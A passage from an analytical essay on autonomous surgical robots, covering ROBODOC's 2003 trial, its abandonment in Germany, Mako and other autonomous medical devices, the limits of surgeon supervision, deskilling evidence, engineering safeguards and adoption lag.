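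Even at its most popular, ROBODOC did only a small share of Germany's hip surgery. Its maker counted 27 machines in the country in May 2001, and most of the hospitals that bought one used it fewer than 100 times. German surgeons replaced about 180,000 hips a year in the mid-2000s. At that rate, 10,000 ROBODOC operations over ten years would be less than 1% of the total.

### The 2003 trial

Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 154 patients to ROBODOC or conventional surgery and followed them for two years.

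| | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 74 | 80 |
| Operations that surgeons had to finish by hand because the system failed | 13 | Not applicable |
| Average length of operation | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Average difference in leg length afterward | 1.8 mm | 9.6 mm |
| Average tilt of the stem within the bone | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Patients with a dislocated hip | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
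| Repeat surgery for dislocation or severe limping | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

The robot placed the implant more accurately, and its patients had somewhat better scores during the first year, but the difference in scores had disappeared by two years. About 18% of the ROBODOC patients dislocated their new hip, compared with 4% of the others. The 18% is based on 61 patients and excludes the 13 whose surgeons had to take over from the robot. Even if none of those 13 had a dislocation, the robot group's rate would be 15%.

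When surgeons reopened the hips, they found a ruptured gluteus medius tendon in every one of these patients. The gluteus medius is a muscle that runs from the pelvis to the top of the thighbone and keeps the pelvis level when a person stands on one leg. Honl and colleagues concluded that muscle damage had probably caused the extra dislocations.

ROBODOC needed a wider opening than a surgeon did, and its cutter could only follow the planned path, so it could not work around muscle or change course when it met resistance. The orthopedic surgeon Joachim Hassenpflug, writing in Healio's *Robotic surgery*, blamed the muscle damage on both the cutter and the instruments that held the tissue aside, and the nerve injuries on the long time the leg spent rigidly clamped. Stevens's safeguards did not protect the tissue around the bone, though they may have worked as designed.

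Other studies reported better results for ROBODOC. *Active Robotics for Total Hip Arthroplasty* describes a German series of 870 first-time hip replacements in which complications were about as common as in conventional surgery and no thighbone broke during an operation. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* reports that a Japanese trial by Nishihara and colleagues recorded five such fractures in its manual group. The robot may therefore have prevented thighbone fractures while causing a different serious injury.

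The evidence on dislocation depends heavily on one trial. *Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy* pooled randomized trials and counted 12 dislocations after robotic surgery, or 4.4%, compared with 0.7% after manual surgery. If the pool includes Honl's trial, as seems likely, 11 of the 12 occurred in that trial.

Hassenpflug also reported that surgeons did not know exactly where the implant should go, even though the robot could cut to within a tenth of a millimeter in some cases. Surgeons disagreed, for example, about whether to correct an abnormal twist in a patient's thighbone. Better engineering could not have settled such questions. Twenty years later, in *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty* (2026), a panel of surgeons still described the safest position for each patient as undefined.

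### How Germany gave it up

Some German specialists had warned against the robots by 1999, with little effect. Public opinion turned in January 2003, when the magazine *Der Spiegel* published an article on injured patients. Götz founded a patients' group the same month. A health insurer then commissioned a report from the medical advisory service of Germany's public insurers. The service reviewed 60 publications and concluded in April 2004 that ROBODOC was at best experimental. It found no proof that robotic surgery was better than surgery by hand, and it found signs that complications were more common with the robot.

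On May 4, 2004, the federal agency for medical devices published its own critical statement. According to *Operationsroboter* (Caetano da Rosa, 2008), hospitals then shut down all their hip robots. Martin Börner, the Frankfurt surgeon who had used ROBODOC most, thought the robots might still have been running in 2008 if patients had not protested. The trial evidence alone had not stopped hospitals from using the robots, since Honl's results had come out nine months before the shutdown.

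Patients brought about 200 cases in Germany, and some received five-figure settlements. In June 2006, the Federal Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who had suffered nerve damage and a blood clot after a ROBODOC operation in 1995. It held that doctors using a new method had to give patients additional information about it. But the woman lost, because her doctors had warned her of the risk of the injury she suffered. Patients also had to prove that a treatment error had harmed them, which was difficult when few studies had measured the robot's risks.

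Eight German patients sued ROBODOC's manufacturer in California in December 2004, alleging damage to their muscles, nerves and bones. The judge ruled that the case belonged in Germany and dismissed it without deciding whether the robot was defective. The case therefore didn't settle who is liable when an active robot injures someone.

### The company's collapse and the FDA's clearance

Integrated Surgical Systems laid off all its employees and ceased operations on June 2, 2005 (Integrated Surgical Systems, 2005). AORN's *Surgical Robots* reported that the closure followed the dismissal of the California lawsuit, so a court award probably did not cause it. The company had lost its main market the year before, when German hospitals stopped using the robot and renewing their maintenance contracts.

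The company's finances were weak even before the German scandal. It had 120 employees in 2000 but only 54 by May 2001, well before the *Spiegel* article. In 2000 it earned $5.9 million in revenue and spent $4.2 million on research and development.

The loss of insurance then delayed the American trial. Integrated Surgical Systems' *Form 10-KSB* (2007) says that the insurer canceled the company's product liability policy in June 2004 because the company could not pay the premiums. From June 2005 to June 2006, the company sponsored no trial sites because it had no coverage. It obtained a smaller policy in September 2006 and reopened three sites. By the end of that year, six years after the trial began, it had enrolled 109 of the planned 188 patients. Despite the California lawsuit, the filing says the company had experienced no liability claims, which may mean none that it had to pay.

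New investors revived the business, and a company called Curexo took over its assets in 2007. *ROBODOC advances* reports that $12 million of new money paid to finish the trials and the application. The FDA cleared ROBODOC through the 510(k) route on August 6, 2008, almost 16 years after the first operation. The company named three predicates, none of which cut tissue by itself: da Vinci, a brain surgery robot called NeuroMate, and the Tactile Guidance System.

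Melkerson, who in the early 1990s had emphasized the lack of direct human control, signed the clearance letter. The company's summary now described ROBODOC as working "under direct control by the surgeon", although the robot still milled a planned cavity while the surgeon watched. The FDA had found a way to treat an active robot as equivalent to robots that a surgeon moved or used to position instruments.

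By then, surgeons had used the machine in more than 24,000 joint replacements worldwide, according to its maker, which had renamed itself ROBODOC. If that figure and the German count are both right, about 14,000 of those were outside Germany.

### CASPAR

ROBODOC's main competitor was CASPAR, a German robot that milled bone in much the same way. Surgeons in Erlangen first used it on a patient in December 1997, and 33 German hospitals eventually had one. In 2000 its maker, orto Maquet, predicted that robots would be standard in European operating rooms within five years. According to Integrated Surgical Systems, orto Maquet ceased operations in May 2001. Another company bought the robot but closed in 2004 because it was not profitable enough.

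CASPAR's patients had similar injuries. *Evidence for robots* (Shenoy and Nathwani, 2017) cites a study in which CASPAR operations took longer than conventional ones and more often left patients with weak hip muscles and a limp. Since different robots from two companies were both linked to problems with the muscles around the hip, the cause was probably how active robots reached and milled the bone.

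Active robots could also fail commercially without injuring anyone. Shenoy and Nathwani describe a team led by Johan Bellemans that used one for 25 knee replacements and placed every implant within one degree of the intended alignment. But the surgeons stopped using the robot because it was slow, complicated and extremely expensive to run.

### Mako

The robot that became common in orthopedic surgery is Mako, a semi-active robot for hip and knee replacements. Its original manufacturer, MAKO Surgical, told the FDA that the surgeon plans the operation on a CT scan and guides the cutting tool by hand, while the robot's arm keeps the tool within the planned boundaries. The FDA (2008) cleared the second version of the company's knee robot, then called the Tactile Guidance System, three months after it cleared ROBODOC.

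Stryker, the implant company that now owns Mako, had more than 3,000 of the robots installed worldwide by the end of 2025, according to ORTHOWORLD. Surgeons used Mako for two thirds of the knee implants and one third of the hip implants that Stryker sold in the United States. *Stryker CEO Kevin Lobo says robots now do 2 of every 3 knee replacements* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes the knee figure sound like a share of all knee surgery. Stryker counts more than two million Mako procedures in 46 countries.

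Mako places implants accurately. Shenoy and Nathwani describe a randomized trial of partial knee replacements in which surgeons placed the parts within two degrees of the plan more often with Mako than without it. It is less clear whether patients do better. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty*, a review from October 2026, cites a study of more than 16,000 matched patients in which 0.09% returned to the hospital with a dislocation after robotic surgery and 0.39% after conventional surgery. But patients were not assigned at random, so the surgeons who used robots may have been more skilled or had healthier patients. The Asia-Pacific panel concluded that robots do not significantly reduce dislocations.

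Pooling the evidence can also mislead. *Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Hip Arthroplasty* points out that some reviews combine first-generation robots with today's semi-active ones. Dislocations after ROBODOC surgery could then make Mako look worse than it is.

Mako and the robot sold by Integrated Surgical Systems differed in both design and company backing, so comparing them doesn't show how much Mako's success came from having the surgeon hold the tool. A surgeon who meets resistance or sees muscle in the way can react immediately, and Mako requires less trust than a machine that cuts alone. But Stryker can also use Mako to sell its own implants, and it has far more money and sales staff than Integrated Surgical Systems had. Integrated Surgical Systems' robot worked with several manufacturers' implants, and those manufacturers also sold the hand tools that competed with the robot.

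### The claim that autonomy never stalled

If Gumbs and colleagues are right that medicine already accepts autonomous machines, autonomy took hold in the procedures that suit it rather than stalling. People may overlook this because they are waiting for a robot that performs a whole abdominal operation. Four kinds of machine best support the argument.

**Laser eye surgery.** An excimer laser corrects short sight by removing thin layers from the center of the cornea with pulses of ultraviolet light. The depth to remove, in micrometers, is approximately

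t = S²D/3

where S is the width of the treated area in millimeters and D is the correction in diopters. A correction of three diopters over six millimeters takes off 36 micrometers, about half the thickness of a human hair. No surgeon could shape the cornea that finely with a blade.

The surgeon measures the eye, checks that the cornea is thick enough, and decides what correction the patient needs. In many operations, a second laser first cuts a flap in the cornea. Gumbs's group describes both lasers as running a programmed sequence. The excimer laser follows the eye's movements with its beam and pauses if the eye moves too far.

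Surgeons have treated tens of millions of eyes this way. In studies by the FDA and its partners, published by Eydelman and colleagues in 2017, no more than 4% of patients were dissatisfied with their vision afterward. But more than 40% of those who had no visual symptoms beforehand reported at least one new symptom, such as halos around lights, three months later.

Radiosurgery destroys a tumor with many beams of radiation that meet inside it. Doctors outline the tumor on a scan and prescribe the dose, software calculates the beams, and the doctors and a physicist approve the plan. The machine then delivers it while the staff watch from another room. CyberKnife, which carries its radiation source on a robotic arm, takes X-rays during treatment and corrects its aim automatically. It can also follow a lung tumor as the patient breathes, but the doctors still set the target and the dose.

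Doctors have treated more than a million patients with the older Gamma Knife, which aims its beams without a robotic arm. There is good evidence that radiosurgery helps some patients. Andrews and colleagues reported in 2004 that adding it to whole-brain radiation lengthened median survival from 4.9 to 6.5 months in patients with a single brain metastasis. That trial tested the treatment, not whether a machine should aim the beams, but a human could not aim them by hand.

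The **AquaBeam** robot removes excess prostate tissue that blocks the flow of urine. The surgeon inserts the instrument through the urethra, views the prostate with ultrasound, and marks which tissue to remove and which to spare. The robot then follows this map with a high-pressure water jet, controlling the jet's depth and angle. The surgeon watches the ultrasound image, can pause the jet, and treats any bleeding afterward.

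When Ropp wrote about PROBOT, the earlier British prostate robot, surgeons had tried it on only five patients. AquaBeam reached the US market in 2017 with better evidence of benefit. In *WATER* (2018), a company-funded trial, Gilling and colleagues randomly assigned 181 men to AquaBeam or the standard operation. Both relieved symptoms about equally, but 10% of sexually active men lost the ability to ejaculate after AquaBeam, compared with 36% after the standard operation. The robot removed tissue in about four minutes, compared with 27 by hand, but preparation made the whole operation take about as long as the standard one.

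Surgeons have since treated tens of thousands of men with AquaBeam. In 2024 the FDA cleared a successor, Hydros, whose software helps the surgeon draw the map.

**ARTAS.** ARTAS removes follicles from the back of the scalp for hair transplants. The surgeon marks the area, stretches the skin in a frame, and sets the spacing and depth of the cuts. Cameras find the hairs, and the robot selects each follicle, works out its angle and cuts around it. It therefore makes more choices during the procedure than the other three machines, but a bad choice usually destroys only one follicle.

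ARTAS is also the least successful of the four. Its maker, Restoration Robotics, sold a few hundred systems, lost money and merged with another company in 2019. Most hair surgeons still use hand-held tools, which are cheaper and can produce similar results.

These machines treat soft tissue but avoid much of what makes it difficult. Light and radiation don't push on the tissue, ARTAS stretches the skin before cutting it, and AquaBeam works inside one organ that the surgeon has just mapped.

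The claim that autonomy was adopted for the tasks that suited it also risks being circular, since anyone can say after the fact that a successful machine suited its task. In 1994, bone milling seemed very well suited to autonomy, because the surgeon could plan the whole cut and stop the robot with a button. The claim is useful only if it explains why ROBODOC failed under those conditions while eye lasers succeeded.

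### Comparing the cases

| | ROBODOC | Mako | Eye lasers | Radiosurgery | AquaBeam | ARTAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tissue** | Bone, reached through muscle | Bone, reached through muscle | Cornea | Brain and other organs | Prostate | Scalp |
| **Planning in advance** | Whole cut | Whole cut, with checks during surgery | Whole treatment | Whole treatment, with corrections for movement | Whole cut, mapped during the operation | Area and settings, but not each follicle |
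| **Stopping safely** | Easy to stop, but the surgeon may have to finish by hand | The surgeon stops moving the tool | Easy, and treatment can usually resume | Easy, and treatment can usually resume | Easy, though bleeding may need treatment | Easy between follicles |
| **Measured benefit** | Better fit and fewer fractures, but no lasting gain in function | More accurate placement, mixed evidence on health | Good vision without glasses for most patients | Longer survival for some patients | Similar relief with fewer sexual side effects | Less manual work, little evidence of better results |
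| **Who gained** | Mainly hospitals, through publicity | Stryker, through implant sales, and surgeons | Patients, and the clinics they paid | Patients and hospitals | Patients and the manufacturer | Some clinics |
| **US route to market** | 510(k), after years on the premarket approval route | 510(k) | Premarket approval | 510(k) for CyberKnife | De Novo | 510(k) |
| **Outcome** | Abandoned in Germany, limited use elsewhere | Common | Routine | Routine | Growing | Small market |

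The successes differed from the failure, ROBODOC, most clearly in what patients gained. Eye lasers, radiosurgery and AquaBeam each offered something that the usual treatment did not. ROBODOC offered a better-fitting implant, but after two years its patients were no better off than those who had the usual surgery, and in Honl's trial more of them needed another operation. Planning and stopping don't distinguish the successes from ROBODOC, because it did well on both.

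### Which explanations the cases support

ROBODOC is evidence that inaccurate cutting alone does not explain why autonomy failed. Besides accurate cuts, a hip replacement has to leave the muscles working, and ROBODOC failed to complete 18% of the operations in Honl's trial. Although the robot had the advantage of working on bone, its worst known problem was damage to soft tissue. This supports a broader version of the capability argument, in which a robot has to perform the whole operation well, including the parts beyond cutting.

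The long American approval process gives some support to the regulation argument. ROBODOC's maker had to run trials for years without access to the largest market for medical devices, and it ran out of money before it could finish. However, Germany let hospitals buy the robot almost immediately, and it failed there because of its poor results. The FDA's demand for more evidence probably spared some American patients the injuries that German patients suffered.

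Liability held back surgical robots more through the price of insurance than through lawsuits. Many patients sued, but most did so after the robot's reputation had collapsed, and the company closed without a judgment against it. A small company that couldn't afford insurance couldn't test its robot on patients, which delayed the evidence that regulators wanted.

The demand argument explains CASPAR and the abandoned knee robot well, because both were accurate machines that didn't earn their cost. It explains ROBODOC less well, since German hospitals and patients wanted the robot at first, largely because they expected better results. Once the benefits failed to appear and the injuries became public, hospitals had little reason to keep a machine that made each operation 25 minutes longer. The economics were better for laser eye surgery, because patients usually paid for it themselves and received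 the benefit, whereas with Sedasys the insurer kept most of the saving.

It was also hard to prove an advantage in hip surgery, because the conventional operation already worked very well. ROBODOC's supporters hoped that a closer fit would make implants last longer. According to Caetano da Rosa, testing that would have taken about 15 years of follow-up, and no manufacturer could wait that long.

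## Whether a supervising surgeon can step in in time

Surgeons watched ROBODOC mill and could stop it at any moment, but they didn't prevent the muscle injuries. Most plans for autonomous surgery still rely on a person to watch and take over. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* predicts that surgeons will move toward supervision while remaining in charge of the operation.

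To take over, a surgeon has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and do it. ROBODOC's users may have failed at the first step, since Honl's group reported the ruptured tendons only after surgeons had reopened the patients' hips.

### A torn vessel, second by second

There appear to be no published takeover times for surgeons supervising an autonomous robot. The closest evidence comes from cars that drive themselves but alert the driver when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers, measuring the time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis of 520 cases, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the overall average was 2.72 seconds. Across 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers,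 the average was 1.14 seconds.

Even drivers with nothing else to do need time to understand the scene. In an experiment the review cites, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone added less than half a second.

Suppose a robot's instrument starts moving toward an artery 10 millimeters away. Yee and colleagues limited their rabbit robot to 50 millimeters per second, at which speed the instrument would reach the artery in a fifth of a second. The arm also needs time to stop. Yee's group measured a delay of 85 milliseconds followed by a gradual response with a time constant of 205 milliseconds, so an arm moving steadily lags its commands by about 0.29 seconds. If a stop command only freezes the target position, the arm still travels the distance it was lagging, which is 14.5 millimeters at full speed, though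 emergency brakes could shorten that.

The surgeon can spare the artery only if

d > v(t + 0.29)

where d is the distance to the artery, v is the instrument's speed and t is the surgeon's response time in seconds. The table applies this to an artery 10 millimeters away. The last two response times come from *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020), which tested a control that guides drivers by touch as they take over.

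| Average response time | Source of the figure | Fastest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 seconds | Manufacturers' reports | 7.0 mm per second |
| 2.72 seconds | Published driving studies | 3.3 mm per second |
| 4.4 seconds | Drivers with guidance by touch | 2.1 mm per second |
| 8.0 seconds | The same drivers without it | 1.2 mm per second |

The robot that cut kidney models moved at 2 millimeters per second, which is slow enough for all but the last row. But these are averages, and Liang, Calvert and van Lint found that some drivers take much longer. The drivers had also received an alert, whereas a surgeon might have to notice the wrong movement unaided. A surgeon who is already watching with a foot on a stop pedal, though, could probably react faster than a driver who has to regain control of a car.

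A delay of a few seconds matters less once a small artery has torn. At an assumed rate of 60 milliliters a minute, the artery would lose about 3 milliliters of blood in 2.72 seconds. The surgeon then has the harder task of finding the torn end while blood covers the view, using instruments that the robot was moving a moment earlier. A bile duct cut by mistake might be less obvious, so the surgeon might not intervene at all.

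### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder for the human. Her main examples were industrial plants, where designers automate what they can and leave the operator to handle everything else, including the rarest and most difficult situations. But operators who seldom run the plant by hand lose the skill to do so. Even a motivated person can't watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it.

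The more reliable a machine is, the less practiced and attentive its supervisor tends to be. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also pointed out that the first supervisors had learned by running plants manually, which later generations would not have done.

If a gallbladder robot made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 operations, a surgeon who supervised 200 operations a year would face one about every five years. Practice also seems to help surgeons catch mistakes. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a July 2026 review, says that experienced robotic surgeons are better at detecting and correcting errors in complex operations because the basic movements no longer take up all their attention. Surgeons who only supervised would have fewer chances to develop that ability.

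Familiarity with a robot can also delay intervention. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared novice, intermediate and experienced users who supervised a moving robot and could step in if needed. Novices reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stalling near a wall. People who knew the robot better gave it more time to solve the problem. Waiting is reasonable when a robot is stuck in a corridor, but it would be dangerous when a surgical robot is operating near an artery.

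### When doctors trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is good reason to doubt it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When they were wrong, the least experienced radiologists got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%.

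A surgeon who approves a robot's plan has a similar task, and the mammography results suggest that experience would help but not be enough. The experiment probably overstates the danger for a robot with a known record of mistakes, because the radiologists had no such record to make them suspicious.

### Whether doctors lose skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The centers switched the AI on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three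 months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but adjusting for age and sex did not remove the difference. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063 per examination.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found no other direct evidence that medical AI causes doctors to lose skill. It points out that seasonal variation, longer-term trends or other differences between the patients could explain the drop.

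A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
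| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Their detection rate afterward was still higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each examination. The result for this group is less certain because three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was gone were 0.93 times what they had been before (margin of error 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian result makes a loss that large unlikely among its experienced doctors, although the two studies counted different growths.

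Loss of skill is therefore possible but unproven in colonoscopy. The risk could be greater in autonomous surgery. The doctors in both studies still handled the camera and searched the bowel themselves, but a surgeon who supervised a robot for years would no longer practice any part of the operation.

One solution is to automate secondary tasks and leave the surgeon operating. In *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, a robot suctioned away blood while a person teleoperated the main instruments. The operators finished faster and reported less mental effort than when they also controlled the suction. This approach keeps the surgeon attentive and practiced, but it means the surgeon can't supervise several operations at once.

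### What engineers can do

Engineers have four main ways to make a robot less dependent on a quick human reaction.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden zones | Movement across a mapped boundary | Vessels missing from the map, and mistakes inside the permitted area |
| Pausing when uncertain | Situations unlike the robot's training | Mistakes the software makes with confidence |
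| Approval before irreversible steps | Wrong plans that the surgeon recognizes | Slips after approval, hidden anatomy and careless approvals |
| Slower motion near vessels | Wrong movements that the surgeon can see developing | Vessels the robot hasn't recognized |

Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, built a boundary that also slows the robot down. They drew an egg-shaped permitted zone around the stitch and calculated

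h = 1 − (x²/a² + y²/b² + z²/c²)

where x, y and z give the instrument's position relative to the center, and a, b and c are the zone's half-widths. The value of h is 1 at the center and 0 at the edge. The controller caps the instrument's outward speed at a multiple of h, so the instrument can approach the edge only ever more slowly and can't cross it. This works even if nobody is watching. But a person set the zone by hand, and the team applied the method only to a recorded movement from a simulator. In a patient, the zone would have to move with the tissue.

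The same group tested whether software could detect situations it couldn't handle. They trained several policies on the same demonstrations and measured how much the policies' proposed movements differed. When the simulated robot dropped its needle at step 8, the software didn't flag a problem until step 30, perhaps because the needle was mostly hidden from the camera. The policy could have kept moving the robot without a needle for those 22 steps.

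*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) tested pausing for human help on a physical research version of the da Vinci robot. The task was to pull pieces of chicken and beef into a chosen shape, with five neural networks each proposing a movement. The change in the networks' disagreement after the first movement was a good predictor of failure, though the amount of disagreement at any one moment was a poor one. If the disagreement didn't shrink enough, the robot stopped and a person finished the task by teleoperation.

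Without pausing, the robot would have failed in 21 of 40 trials, which included situations unlike its training. When it could pause for help, based on its networks' disagreement about position, it failed in only two. It asked for help in 23 trials, four of them unnecessarily. The paper reports that the robot worked autonomously in about 79% of trials, but that figure counts only the 19 trials that needed no help, 15 of which the robot did without asking. It worked alone in 17 of the 40 trials and failed in two of those. A surgeon who looked away whenever the robot seemed confident would therefore have missed a failure in about 12% of those 17 trials. A failure here meant the tissue ended up in the wrong shape, which is much less serious than a torn vessel.

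Frequent requests for help also make it difficult to supervise several robots. If three of these robots started similar tasks together, two or more would request help right away about 61% of the time. No published experiment appears to have tested one surgeon supervising several autonomous surgical robots. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), people supervised one robot while doing a separate tracking task. Their tracking scores averaged 82% at normal speed but fell below 75% whenever they interrupted the robot. Requests for help didn't seem to reduce their trust in the robot, which averaged 7.0 after a request and 6.6 after a failure.

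Approval gives the surgeon time to think, so reaction speed is not a problem. Yee's group combined an operator's permission with automatic checks. The robot could switch on the cutting current only if the policy requested it strongly enough and twice in a row, the cutting instrument's jaws were closed, the system was armed, and the operator had released a safety lock. The jaws were closed in every recorded sample of cutting under the policy's control. These checks prevent accidental firing, but none tests whether the jaws are holding the right tissue.

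A supervising surgeon could mistake the common bile duct for another duct, just as the robot might. If both made this mistake, the surgeon would approve the cut, the software would not pause, and slower motion would only delay the injury.

### Why a better robot could injure more patients

Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake in a fraction e of operations, and the supervisor catches a fraction s of those mistakes in time. The injury rate is then e(1 − s). The supervised robot is safer than a surgeon operating by hand only if this rate is lower than the surgeon's own.

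If s stayed the same as robots improved, every improvement would make patients safer. But Bainbridge's argument implies that s may fall as mistakes become rarer. The figures below are invented, except for the surgeon's 0.5%, which matches the rate of bile duct injuries among Medicare patients.

| | Dangerous mistakes | Caught in time | Patients injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon operating by hand | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.5% |
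| Early robot, attentive supervisor | 5% | 95% | 0.25% |
| Better robot, inattentive supervisor | 2% | 60% | 0.8% |
| Robot proven safe without supervision | 0.3% | None | 0.3% |

In this example, the better robot injures more patients than the early robot, the surgeon or the fully autonomous robot. If something like this happens in practice, the middle levels of autonomy could be the most dangerous, and hospitals would have good reason to keep surgeons at the console until a robot could operate without supervision. But if supervisors stay alert, or safeguards catch what they miss, developers can add autonomy one task at a time and collect evidence as they go.

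### A trial that would decide it

It is uncertain how often a supervising surgeon would step in in time, and particularly whether this would happen less often when mistakes are rare. Researchers could measure this by having surgeons supervise realistic simulated operations over several months. They would program the robot to make mistakes, such as moving toward an artery, in one in five operations for some surgeons and one in 50 for others. They would assign surgeons to these groups at random, have a third group operate by hand, and test everyone's manual skill before and after.

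Surgeons would have to catch 29 planted mistakes in a row to show that they catch at least 90%, by the same calculation that gave 31% for SRT-H's eight successes. That would take about 145 operations in the first group and 1,450 in the second, shared among many surgeons. Surgeons who knew about the planted mistakes would probably watch more closely than usual, so a poor result would be more convincing than a good one.

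A good result would justify a trial in patients, but that trial would have to be much larger. It would need about 9,400 patients in each group to reliably distinguish an injury rate of 0.25% from the surgeon's 0.5%.

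## How obstacles outside capability slow the adoption of a technology

Even a successful trial of that size would not make autonomous robots routine. A regulator would still have to authorize the robot, insurers would have to decide what to pay, surgeons would have to learn to supervise it, and hospitals would have to staff their operating rooms differently. The adoption lag is the time between when a technology can do a task and when people routinely use it to do so. It can last decades even when nobody's safety is at stake.

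Electricity is a well-studied example, and *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) cites the economic historian Paul David's work on it. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also required them to hire and train workers differently.

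### Adding up the stages

Suppose a surgical robot has to pass through six stages. The durations here are invented.

| Stage | What has to happen | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Engineers build a robot that can do the operation | 6 |
| Evidence | Trials measure how safe and useful it is | 4 |
| Approval | A regulator allows its sale | 1 |
| Payment | Insurers and hospitals settle who pays for it | 3 |
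| Training | Surgeons and nurses learn to work with it | 2 |
| Reorganization | Hospitals change their staffing, rooms and schedules | 4 |

If each stage starts only when the one before it ends, the robot takes 20 years to become routine, and 14 of those years are adoption lag. Engineers who worked twice as fast would save three years, or 15% of the total, but would not shorten the lag.

Now suppose hospitals train their staff and reorganize while the trials, approval and payment decisions are going on. Using the first letter of each stage, with T for training, the total becomes

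D + max(E + A + P, T + R)

which is 6 + 8 = 14 years.

| | Stages in sequence | Training and reorganization alongside the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 20 years | 14 years |
| Development twice as fast | 17 years (15% shorter) | 11 years (21% shorter) |
| Instant development | 14 years (30% shorter) | 8 years (43% shorter) |
| Development and evidence both twice as fast | 15 years (25% shorter) | 9 years (36% shorter) |

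Faster development saves the same number of years in both columns, but those years are a larger share of the total when less time is lost elsewhere. When stages overlap, speeding up one of them can also stop helping. If development and evidence gathering were both twice as fast, even quicker trials would save no time, because hospitals would still need six years for training and reorganization.

Technologies don't always go through the stages in order or complete them all. German hospitals adopted ROBODOC before there was good evidence for it. Regulators approved Sedasys, but it failed largely because of payment problems.

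### Speeding up part of a job

Reorganization matters partly because a machine usually speeds up only part of a job. If it does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall gain in speed is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The share of time that one part of a job takes limits how much speeding up that part can help, a rule computer designers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical scans, spends 40% of the working day reading images. Software that made reading ten times as fast would let the radiologist do 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56, times as much work. Even if reading took no time, the radiologist could do only 1.67 times as much, because they would still have to talk to other doctors, perform procedures and supervise staff.

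The formula can overestimate the gain, because a machine may add work elsewhere. For example, preparing the AquaBeam robot used up most of the time the robot saved in removing tissue.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's position

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that four processes each have their own speed limit: inventing a method, turning it into a product, people deciding to use the product, and its spread through society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that their argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing. Laws won't change and hospitals won't reorganize just because models improve. They point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it.

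They also warn that having access to a technology doesn't mean people use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest in work where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier research, they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They attribute this largely to safety, because it is hard to test a complex model under every condition it will meet.

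In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated in November their main claim that human and organizational change would limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities would. But they also criticized people who treat today's institutions as fixed. If clinical trials delay the benefits of drugs that AI helps discover, they want researchers to ask how testing could become faster.

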